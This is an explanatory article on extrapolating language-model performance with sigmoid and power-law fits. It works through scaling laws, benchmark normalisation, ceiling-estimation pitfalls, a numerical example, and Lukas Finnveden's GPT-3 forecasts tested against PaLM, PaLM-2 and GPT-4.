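# Sigmoid and power-law fits for extrapolating the performance of large language models

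## Compute, loss, benchmark scores and the curves drawn through them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large quantities of text and code. Scaling extrapolation is a method of forecasting how well future models will perform. A forecaster plots the results of existing models against some measure of their size or age, fits a curve to the points and extends it to larger or later models. The two most common types of curve are the power law, in which error shrinks by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in computing power, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. The two can be almost impossible to tell apart over the range of existing results, but their forecasts may differ widely.

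### Training compute and loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it learns by predicting the next token over and over. Its predictions depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, which training nudges after each batch of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple estimate. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much as the prediction did. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

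training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Because compute differs between models by factors of millions, charts usually show it on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average over all tokens is the model's loss, also called cross-entropy. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. No model can reach zero on real text, because the same opening words can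 continue in many ways. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits loss into an irreducible part, which estimates the inherent unpredictability (the entropy) of the data, and a reducible part that more compute can shrink.

The field began with the finding that loss falls very regularly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when compute was allocated optimally, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Ten times the compute multiplied loss by about 0.89. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, with no sign of bending at the upper end. They explained that it had to bend eventually, because the entropy of text keeps loss above zero, while the formula lets it fall toward zero. The compute law also contradicted a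 companion law for the amount of training data when both were extended to around 10^12 parameters and a loss of about 1.7, though they considered that crossing point uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs. With N for parameters and T for training tokens, it reads:

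loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/T^0.28

The first term estimates the entropy of text, the second is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. These numbers give a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, so Gopher was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending extra compute mostly on size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' fixed learning-rate schedule, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Kaplan and colleagues' extrapolation, the first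 famous one in this field, therefore led to wrong practical advice even though its curves fitted well.

Researchers still disagree about why loss follows a power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes that more training data lets a model use words further back in the text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance as a power law, so detecting it at longer range takes more data. Each extension of the usable range lowers the uncertainty about the next token, also by a power law. Combining the two measured exponents gives an exponent for loss that matched the results of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power laws for models trained on random walks through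 a random network, even though those data contain no power laws. For now, anyone who extrapolates a loss curve is relying mainly on the fact that it has held so far.

### Benchmark scores

Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can solve a mathematics problem or repair a program. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right. Accuracy can stay the same when loss falls. If a model raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 2%, its loss on that answer drops by 0.69, but its accuracy does not change as long as it still assigns a higher probability to another answer.

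Accuracy also has hard limits at both ends. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns 25%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes how to put many tests on one scale, points out that even a perfect model may score below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. Scores stay at the guessing level for models much too weak for a test, climb as models get stronger, and level off near the maximum for models much too strong for it. This is the basic reason for drawing an S-shaped curve through benchmark results.

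To compare tests with different guessing levels, researchers convert raw scores into normalised scores:

normalised score = (raw score − guessing level) / (best possible score − guessing level)

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation for a public ranking of models, gives the example of GPQA, a science test with four options per question. A model that answers 60% correctly has a normalised score of (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.47. It is therefore less than halfway from guessing to a perfect score, which is not obvious from the raw score.

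The best possible score is often a guess as well. *Included benchmarks*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports an error rate of 43% in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. If only 57% of the items can be scored correctly, a raw score of 40% becomes a normalised score of 0.70. A forecaster who did not know about the errors would have placed the same model at 0.40. A point's vertical position also depends on the software used to run the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes implementations of MMLU, a four-option test, that produced widely different scores and even changed the order of the models.

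### The two formulas

With C for training compute, the power law with a limit is

error = E + D/C^B

where error may be loss or the share of wrong answers. E is the limit that error approaches and never reaches, D sets the scale, and B sets how fast the removable part of the error shrinks. If B is 0.5, a hundred times more compute leaves one tenth of it. Including E matters a good deal in practice: Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving it out can make the exponent come out at less than half its proper value.

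The logistic curve, the usual form of sigmoid, is

score = A/(1 + (M/C)^B)

for a normalised score. A is the ceiling. M is the midpoint, the amount of compute at which the score reaches half of A; on a logarithmic compute axis the curve is steepest there and begins to slow down. B is the steepness. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use the same curve with one more term for a starting score above zero, and they point out that a training method with a fast early rise can still lose to a slower one that has a higher ceiling.

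If A is 0.9, B is 0.5 and M is 10^24 FLOP, the score is 0.08 at 10^22 FLOP, 0.22 at 10^23, 0.45 at the midpoint, 0.68 at 10^25 and 0.82 at 10^26. The gains are symmetric around the midpoint, so fitting a logistic curve assumes that a score approaches its ceiling the same way it left its floor. Far above the midpoint, the logistic curve approximates a power law with a limit. Neither formula allows for a trend that changes speed partway, so some researchers fit such trends with several power laws joined by smooth bends.

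### Fit error and extrapolation error

Software can find values of A, B and M for almost any set of points. Fit error is the gap between the resulting curve and those points, and extrapolation error is the gap between the curve and results outside the range used for fitting. A small fit error does not guarantee a small extrapolation error.

Two sigmoids can nearly agree at low compute and still give very different forecasts at high compute. Suppose a second sigmoid has half the ceiling of the one above (A = 0.45), the same B, and a midpoint at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The first and second curves give scores of 0.028 and 0.027 respectively at 10^21 FLOP, and 0.082 and 0.075 at 10^22. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can shift a score of 8% by nearly a percentage point, so no measurement in this range could reliably separate the curves. At 10^26 FLOP, however, the first predicts 0.82 and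 the second 0.43. Points low on the slope carry almost no information about the ceiling, but the fitting software still returns a value for it.

Power laws have a similar weakness, because a steeper exponent with a higher limit produces nearly the same curve as a shallower exponent with a lower limit. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) fitted power laws with a limit to the error rate of an image-recognition model trained on increasing amounts of data, using results up to 500 million examples. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 lay almost on top of one another. The closest fit had an exponent of −0.24, but the curve with an exponent of −0.40 best predicted the results between one and two billion examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue convincingly that researchers should judge such curves by extrapolation error.

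*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a more recent example from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. A sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fitted the results with an average R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). Unlike the sigmoid, the straight line has no ceiling, so their predictions must eventually diverge widely. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but varied more for coding and planning. A new generation of models may use ten times the compute of the last, which is well beyond that range.

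One way to measure extrapolation error is a back-test, in which the forecaster hides the results of the largest or latest known models, fits the curve to the rest and compares its prediction with the hidden results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) applied this procedure to models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Back-tests are easy to run in large numbers. But a researcher who has already seen the hidden results may let them influence the choice of curve type, starting point or benchmark, perhaps without noticing.

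A forward prediction is made before anyone has trained or measured the model, which rules that out. Hoffmann and colleagues used their fitted curves to predict that, for Gopher's compute budget, a model a quarter of the size trained on about four times the data would do better. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of benchmarks. But they were predicting which of two designs would do better, which is much easier than predicting a particular score. Forward predictions are also scarce, since each one requires a training run or a wait for somebody else's.

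### The horizontal axis

Compute is the natural horizontal axis when one team trains a family of models in the same way. Using it to compare models from different developers assumes that the same amount of compute yields the same improvement, regardless of the quality of the data and methods.

Loss gets around some of this, since a better method should lower the loss. But the forecaster then needs a second curve, from loss to benchmark score, and the errors of both steps add up. Losses measured on different texts or with different tokenizers are also not comparable. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures in November 2026, measured on a fixed sample of its code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Pachocki acknowledged,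 according to Mint's *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering this number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, despite being almost three years apart.

A third option is a general capability score. Epoch AI computes one by placing each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. The score reflects every kind of improvement, including those from later training. However, it assumes that ability is one-dimensional, and the forecaster must still predict the score of a model that does not exist yet.

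Extrapolating from calendar date requires no knowledge of the models, so it can be done even when developers keep the details secret. But it assumes that money, hardware and ideas will keep arriving at the same pace as in the fitted period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A straight line fitted to the previous two years would have underestimated the best score by more each month.

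## How a sigmoid fit can misread smooth improvement

Fitting a logistic curve means assuming that progress is symmetric around a midpoint, whichever horizontal axis the forecaster chooses. If progress is smooth but not symmetric, the curve can fit the existing scores well and still predict far too much improvement, or a plateau that doesn't occur.

### The two tails of the logistic curve

For a normalised score, the logistic curve is

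score = A/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Far below the midpoint, C is much smaller than M, so (M/C)^B is much larger than 1 and the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Dropping it leaves

score ≈ A × (C/M)^B

A score that has just left the floor therefore grows as C^B, which is a power law. For the other end, subtract the score from the ceiling:

A − score = A/(1 + (C/M)^B)

Far above the midpoint the 1 is again negligible, which gives

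A − score ≈ A × (M/C)^B

Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as C^−B, where C is compute. Khatri and colleagues also derive this power law with a limit from their sigmoid. If B is 0.5, ten times the compute multiplies a very low score by about 3.2, and near the ceiling it divides the remaining gap by about 3.2.

The same B appears in both tails. A forecaster who has only weak models estimates B from the lower tail, and the formula then applies it to the upper one. But the upper tail may need a different B, because the first gains on a benchmark come mostly from its easy questions and the last ones from its hardest. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that overall accuracy combines many questions, each of which improves with compute in its own way, so the shape of the curve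 depends heavily on the mix. A test with many easy questions and a few extremely hard ones would produce a quick rise followed by a long, slow one.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) raise the same objection in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a general study of forecasting with S-curves. Their example is the spread of new technology, where enthusiasts buy first. If enthusiasts behave differently from the reluctant majority, early sales contain no information about when growth will slow or where it will end.

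Some researchers use asymmetric curves instead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses one with a flatter upper tail in a version of its analysis of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. This is more realistic, but it adds another parameter, and researchers cannot determine from weak models' scores how much asymmetry to allow.

### A worked example

Suppose that the share of wrong answers follows a power law exactly:

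error = 0.8 × (C/10^21)^−0.1

In this example, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 21% of the remaining errors, so the score approaches 100% without reaching a plateau below it. A forecaster has noise-free scores of 20.0%, 36.5% and 49.5% for models trained with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and wants to predict the score of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

One option is to fix the ceiling at 100%. The sigmoid's log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), are then linear in the logarithm of compute, so ordinary least squares can fit the curve. The three scores have log-odds of −1.386, −0.556 and −0.019. The best-fit line is −0.654 at 10^22 FLOP and rises by 0.684 per order of magnitude of compute. At 10^26 FLOP it reaches 2.08, a score of 88.9%, while the true score is 74.7%.

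The other option is to let the data determine the ceiling. A logistic curve with a free ceiling has three parameters, so it can pass through three points exactly. The easiest way to find it is to take the reciprocal of the score, which is a constant, 1/A, plus a term that shrinks by the same factor with every order of magnitude. Here the reciprocals are 5.000, 2.743 and 2.019. They fall by 2.257 and then by 0.724, which is 0.321 times as much. If each further fall is again 0.321 times the one before, the reciprocals settle at

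2.019 − 0.724 × 0.321/(1 − 0.321) = 1.677

The ceiling is 1/1.677, or 59.6%, and the prediction for 10^26 FLOP is 59.2%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | True accuracy | Logistic, ceiling fixed at 100% | Logistic, free ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (used in fit) | 20.0% | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| 10^22 (used in fit) | 36.5% | 34.2% | 36.5% |
| 10^23 (used in fit) | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| 10^24 | 59.9% | 67.1% | 56.0% |
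| 10^25 | 68.2% | 80.2% | 58.4% |
| 10^26 | 74.7% | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 100% | 59.6% |
| Exponent of the upper tail | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

With its ceiling fixed at 100%, the logistic curve overshoots by 14 percentage points. Models on the true curve would need about 3.8 × 10^29 FLOP to reach the predicted 88.9%, nearly 4,000 times the compute in the forecast. The overshoot occurs because a logistic curve with this ceiling is symmetric, so it must take as many orders of magnitude of compute to climb from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%. The true curve takes 2.6 for the first climb and 7.0 for the second. The fitted curve runs above the first data point, below the second and above the third, which hints at the problem, but the largest miss is little more than two percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error at these scores is about 1.5 percentage points,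 so a real forecaster could easily attribute the pattern to chance.

The sigmoid with a free ceiling fits the data exactly, but its forecast is 15 points too low. The next model, at 10^24 FLOP, scores 59.9%, which is already above the fitted ceiling. Refitting the curve to the three latest models moves the ceiling to 74.5%, and one more model moves it to 83.9%. Someone who refit the curve with every new model would predict a plateau each time, always somewhat above the current best score.

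### Why early results leave the ceiling undetermined

Rewriting the logistic curve shows where the information about the ceiling is. Let k stand for A/M^B, so that the lower tail is k × C^B. Then

1/score = 1/(k × C^B) + 1/A

While the score is low, the first term is much larger than the second, and the ceiling appears only in the second. Suppose that the forecaster somehow knew k and B exactly. For small changes, calculus gives

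change in score = (score/A)^2 × change in ceiling

Raising the ceiling by one point raises the score by 0.01 points when the score is at a tenth of the ceiling, by 0.25 points at the midpoint and by 0.81 points at 90% of the ceiling. Conversely, a one-point error in a score shifts the estimated ceiling by about 100 points at a tenth of the ceiling, by 4 points at the midpoint and by 1.2 points at 90%. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* derives a nearly identical expression for population growth, in which the sensitivity to the ceiling starts at zero and approaches one on the plateau. In practice the forecaster must also estimate k and B from the same few scores, which makes the estimated ceiling even less certain.

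In the worked example, ordinary noise can change the fitted ceiling substantially. Lowering the middle score by 1.5 points and raising the top one by 1.5, each about one standard error on a 1,000-question test, raises the fitted ceiling from 59.6% to 76.7%. Reversing the two changes lowers it to 52.2%. The true ceiling, 100%, is outside this range.

Sandberg and colleagues studied the problem by simulation. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and sampled it at five points before the midpoint, where its true values run from 0.007 to 0.27. They added random noise to each value with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the first three values. They then estimated the growth rate, ceiling and midpoint together, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look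 more accurate than it is, because it began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, the true ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

Earlier work on a sigmoid growth model found that early data are good for estimating the growth rate but nearly useless for estimating the ceiling, and that the reverse holds after the midpoint. More early data is therefore a poor substitute for later data. In the simulations in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), the fitting software sometimes failed to find an answer when it had points from only the left side of the curve. Adding more points on that side did not fix the problem, and a few points spread along the whole curve worked better than many at one end.

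Real data show the same pattern. *Population Dynamics and Conservation Implications of the Naturally Rewilded Milu Deer* fitted a logistic curve to a growing deer population in two ways, both with an R² above 0.98. The two growth rate estimates differed by 1.3%, but the two maximum population estimates differed by 8.7%. The herd had not yet reached its plateau, and an exponential curve, which has no maximum, fitted almost equally well.

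The same is true of language models. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) measured how far ahead small models could reason as training went on, and fitted the results with a power law and a saturating exponential, which, like a sigmoid, levels off at a ceiling. The data determined the lower bound of each ceiling well, but determined the upper bound poorly for the two models furthest from levelling off. This is expected, because a ceiling cannot be below results that models have already achieved, while early results do little to rule out a much higher one.

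When the data end before the curve bends, the extra parameter for levelling off may not help. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) studied toy systems that discover equations. In its short runs, a power law with a levelling-off term reduced to an ordinary power law, and the plain power law extrapolated better. In five runs of at least 200 epochs, the version with the term did better each time, which a forecaster could not have known from the short runs alone.

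A sigmoid fit can mislead even when the measurements have no noise. Three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve completely, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* acknowledges, but only if the underlying process is logistic. The worked example produced a false plateau from three perfect measurements. Sandberg and colleagues construct a more extreme case, a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide exactly until the one with the lowest ceiling begins to slow. Even infinitely many noiseless measurements from before that point would not be enough to distinguish them. A logistic fit to those measurements would still give a definite ceiling, but its value would come from the choice of formula rather than from the data.

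Sandberg and colleagues found that when early data cannot determine the parameters, the fitted midpoint tends to land close to the latest observation and the fitted ceiling close to twice the current level. They connect this with a long record of forecasts of an imminent peak in world oil production, and with a July 2020 paper that predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections in total, less than a tenth of the eventual number. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on AI forecasting, adds United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off and energy forecasts that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power stalling. Both sets of examples include only failed forecasts, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail, and not all of them came from fitting a sigmoid. But the errors are in the direction one would expect from the mathematics, with the forecasts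 showing trends slowing or ending too early.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance early on. It is better still to estimate the ceiling independently of the fit. In an epidemic, the ceiling might be the size of the population, while in a benchmark it is the share of questions with correct and unambiguous answers, which people can check by hand.

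Without such a check, a fit can produce an implausible ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues added a free ceiling to their curve, which the next part describes, and fitted it to twelve benchmarks. Seven ceilings were 1, and three were between 0.90 and 0.95, which is plausible for tests with some faulty questions. The other two were 0.776 for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and 0.51 for WebQS, a set of factual questions. Krajewski and colleagues consider both unlikely to be correct, and note that all the models used in these two fits scored well short of perfect. Even so, the curve with the 0.51 ceiling predicted the WebQS scores of their larger models with an average error of 0.3 percentage points, against 1.7 for the curve without a free ceiling. Those models had at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest ones in the fit. A wrong ceiling can therefore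 pass a back-test over a short distance, and even make the predictions more accurate.

### A power law that is also an S-curve

The choice between sigmoids and power laws is partly a matter of notation. Krajewski and colleagues assume that the negative logarithm of accuracy, rather than the error rate, follows a power law:

−ln(score) = D/C^B

On a chart with −ln(score) and compute both on logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Solving for the score gives

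score = exp(−D/C^B)

The Gompertz curve is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1 when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Its negative logarithm is a power law in compute, so the same formula can appear as a sigmoid or a power law depending on which quantity is plotted.

The Gompertz curve differs from a logistic curve in where it rises fastest. For each unit of ln C, it rises by B × score × (−ln(score)), which is largest when the score is 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the values of D and B. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% rises by B × score × (1 − score), which is largest at 50%. The Gompertz curve therefore starts to slow down at a lower score and takes longer to approach its ceiling. Its climb from 50% to 90% takes 1.57 times as many orders of magnitude of C as its climb from 10% to 50%.

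The tails also differ. At high scores, −ln(score) is almost the same as the error rate (0.105 against 0.1 at a score of 90%), so the error rate in the upper tail follows an ordinary power law. In the lower tail, the score falls toward zero faster than any power of compute. A fast early rise therefore does not imply an equally fast approach to the ceiling.

The Gompertz curve, fitted to the three models in the worked example by least squares on the logarithm of −ln(score), predicts a score of 81.9% at 10^26 FLOP. This is 7 points too high, about half the error of the logistic curve with the same ceiling and number of parameters. The Gompertz curve does better because it approaches the ceiling more slowly, but it still approaches too quickly for these data.

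Krajewski and colleagues chose this form because a plain power law in error always bends downward when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute, while accuracy on some of their benchmarks, including the science questions of ARC-Easy, first curved upward and only later downward. The form also predicted the scores of their larger models well. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* expected an S-curve overall, but noted that if the last stretch is an exponential approach to the limit on a logarithmic compute axis, the removable error there is a power law of compute.

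A researcher who reports a power law and one who reports a sigmoid may be describing the same results. Their forecasts differ only if their curves have different ceilings or approach them at different rates.

### Where a power law fails in turn

A power law in error sets no lower limit on accuracy. The formula in the worked example gives an accuracy of zero at about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP and −27% at 10^19, where a real model would be guessing. Including such models distorts the fit. If the forecaster adds two models, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, that both score exactly at chance, a power law fitted to the logarithm of the error of all five models has an exponent of 0.079 instead of 0.1 and predicts an accuracy of 69.3% at 10^26 FLOP instead of 74.7%.

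The usual remedy is to leave out the weakest models. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted their power law in log accuracy, they dropped every run that scored less than five percentage points above chance, because those scores varied too much. This works only if enough stronger models remain, and someone has to choose the cutoff. On a new and very hard benchmark, every existing model may fall below it.

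A power law without a limit also fails when the real ceiling is below 100%. A limit can be added, but early results determine it no better than they determine the ceiling of a sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues found that a power law with a free limit predicted a ceiling of 100% for a reinforcement learning run that levelled off near 65%.

The table above also shows how a power-law fit can fail in the same way. Suppose the true curve were the logistic with a ceiling of 59.6%. The first three scores would be the same, so a power law would still fit them perfectly. Even if the limiting error were a free parameter, the fit would set it to zero. The power law would predict 74.7% at 10^26 FLOP for a model that scored 59.2%.

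## The GPT-3 extrapolation of 2020 and the models that tested it

In 2020 Lukas Finnveden fitted straight lines and sigmoids to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's new language model GPT-3 and extended them to much larger models. He compared the curves with newer models in 2022 and 2023, and later collected his three posts on the subject in a series called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. The newer models' average scores were close to his sigmoids. However, this match is a weaker result than it sounds, and the formula for converting loss into compute affected the forecast about as much as the choice between a line and a sigmoid.

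### Eight models and eleven categories

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight OpenAI models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest is GPT-3. Finnveden used OpenAI's few-shot scores for these models, which were measured with some solved examples of the task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and no extra training on it. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description, the smallest model scored 33.5%, the second largest 71.3% and GPT-3 79.3%, compared with 95.6% for people.

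Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into eleven categories: translation, question answering, common sense reasoning, reading comprehension, cloze and completion (choosing or supplying the end of a text), Winograd tests (working out what a pronoun refers to), SuperGLUE (a suite of eight language tests), ANLI (judging whether a statement follows from a text, with questions written to fool language models), SAT analogies, arithmetic, and unscrambling words.

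He then normalised the scores between a floor and a maximum. The floor was the score for random guessing, or for always giving the most common answer. The maximum was harder to determine. Where he knew how well people did, he set it about five points above their score. For translation he had no good data and chose 55 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a reference translation. GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English, which is 0.72 of the way to 55. If the real maximum were 45, the same score would be 0.88 of the way there.

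Finnveden also had to choose how to average the benchmarks. OpenAI's chart of average accuracy over 42 benchmarks bends sharply upward at the end, and he traced much of that bend to arithmetic. Arithmetic accuracy improved suddenly in the largest models, and the category had ten benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 for a typical category. When he weighted every category equally, most of the acceleration disappeared. He acknowledged that this weighting is also odd, because the single SAT analogies test counts as much as all of SuperGLUE.

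### From scores to loss, and from loss to compute

A curve fitted to the scores against model size, the obvious horizontal axis, would have understated what a larger model could do with a suitable amount of text. All eight models read the same amount, which was far more than the small ones needed and barely enough for GPT-3, so the small models were unusually good for their size. GPT-3 has 13 times the parameters of the next-largest model, but the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a drop in loss between them no larger than a well-planned fivefold increase in compute would bring.

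Another forecast from 2020, *Predictions for GPT-N*, did plot the same scores against model size. Read mostly by eye, the plots seemed to show scores levelling off on HellaSwag, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), PIQA (everyday physics) and RACE (reading comprehension). The forecast concluded that about half of the tested skills would not gain much from larger models, but cautioned that eight data points leave a lot of uncertainty. GPT-4 later scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, so at least that plateau was false.

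Finnveden plotted the scores against the logarithm of the loss. This assumes that two models with the same loss will do equally well on benchmarks, whether they reached it through size or more training text. He accepted this because he expected small deviations on single benchmarks to average out.

To turn loss into compute he used a formula by Kaplan and colleagues. With N for parameters and T for training tokens, it is

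loss = [(6.4 × 10^13/N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13/T]^0.103

For each loss, he looked for the N and T that reach it with the fewest operations, 6 × N × T. In these pairs, T grows as N^0.74, and the loss falls as compute to the power −0.044, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.90.

Kaplan and colleagues' direct law from compute to loss was more optimistic, but Finnveden rejected it for large models because of the contradiction described earlier. The most likely explanation was that larger models learn more from each token and need fewer passes over the data, which cannot continue once they need only one pass. His formula assumed a single pass from the start, so it was too optimistic for existing models. GPT-3 took about six times as much compute as the formula gives for its loss. A second set of constants from the same paper would have made his compute estimates two to five times higher,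 and he treated this difference as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### The line and the sigmoid

Finnveden expected an S-curve in principle, with models improving faster and faster as they pick up useful rules of thumb, then slowing down near a limit. But he knew that he couldn't tell from early, noisy data where the curve would bend, so instead of fitting the ceiling, he made all his sigmoids run from 0 to 1 with the midpoint at 0.5. He also fitted straight lines.

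He drew lines because most categories looked roughly straight on the chart. He thought a line might be a decent guide up to about 90% but would then be too optimistic, since progress probably slows before the maximum. Arithmetic, word unscrambling and ANLI were clearly not straight. The first two had stayed flat for the small models and then risen sharply, and on ANLI only GPT-3's score had begun to rise. He drew no lines for these three, and no sigmoid for ANLI.

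He preferred the sigmoids as a median guess, but thought they were more likely to underestimate future scores than overestimate them. The points still seemed to follow a straight line, and he thought they might continue to do so up to 80% or 90%, whereas a logistic curve begins to bend at 50%. He called this speculation and added that the error could go either way.

Fixing the ceiling prevents the false plateaus described earlier, but it does not prevent the overshoot. Finnveden's guess about the direction of the error therefore depended on how straight the points looked, and points from the middle of almost any S-curve look straight.

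### The forecasts

Finnveden estimated that near-optimal scores on these benchmarks would take at least about three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, or roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought a second hundredfold increase might be. If developers only scaled up models like GPT-3, he thought it more likely than not that they would reach such scores with five to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, or 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

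These numbers describe larger copies of GPT-3. For real models he lowered them by about one order of magnitude, weighing better software against obstacles such as a shortage of text. He also thought that methods might become 10 or 100 times more efficient within five years.

The forecasts are specific about compute but not about scores, because they don't define "near-optimal" numerically. It could mean 90% or 98%. On a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%, going from 90% to 98% takes about as much additional compute, in orders of magnitude, as going from 61% to 90%.

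### PaLM in 2022

Google's PaLM was the first real test. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) plotted it on the old chart with sigmoids fitted only to the GPT-3 models, so the comparison tested a forward prediction.

The average was right on trend. SuperGLUE was above its curve, common sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on theirs, and cloze and completion, Winograd, and question answering were below theirs. He had drawn no curve for ANLI in 2020. It improved a lot, which he did not find surprising for something that grows roughly like a sigmoid.

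PaLM's average fell right on the curve, which looked to Finnveden more like a shortfall than a success. The curve represents larger copies of GPT-3, so a model with better methods should score above it. PaLM's developers had reported some improvements to their methods, and two years had passed. Finnveden also wrote that using sigmoids in particular was "never that well-motivated".

Another problem has the opposite effect. Google did not publish a usable loss for PaLM, so he calculated one from the model's size and amount of training text. For GPT-3 he used the measured loss, which was slightly worse than the formula predicts. His chart therefore places GPT-3 too far to the left for its compute and shows PaLM nearly 50 times further along instead of eight. If PaLM also fell short of the formula, its crosses belong further left, where the curves are lower, and its scores would look better relative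 to the trend. Without PaLM's measured loss on the same text, nobody can tell which of the two corrections is larger.

### PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023

In May 2023 Finnveden added two more models. Google had not said how large PaLM-2 was, so he relied on a leak reported by CNBC, which gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. He estimated that a well-planned training run would need 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match PaLM-2, and considered this range fairly safe. Google had published PaLM-2's scores with one solved example per task (one-shot) instead of many, so he refitted the curves to the one-shot scores of GPT-3 and PaLM.

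The results by category were similar to PaLM's. The average was slightly above the trend if the lower compute figure was right and slightly below it if the higher one was, but nobody outside Google knew the actual figure.

For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's score on a coding test from much smaller models, but it published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in Finnveden's collection.

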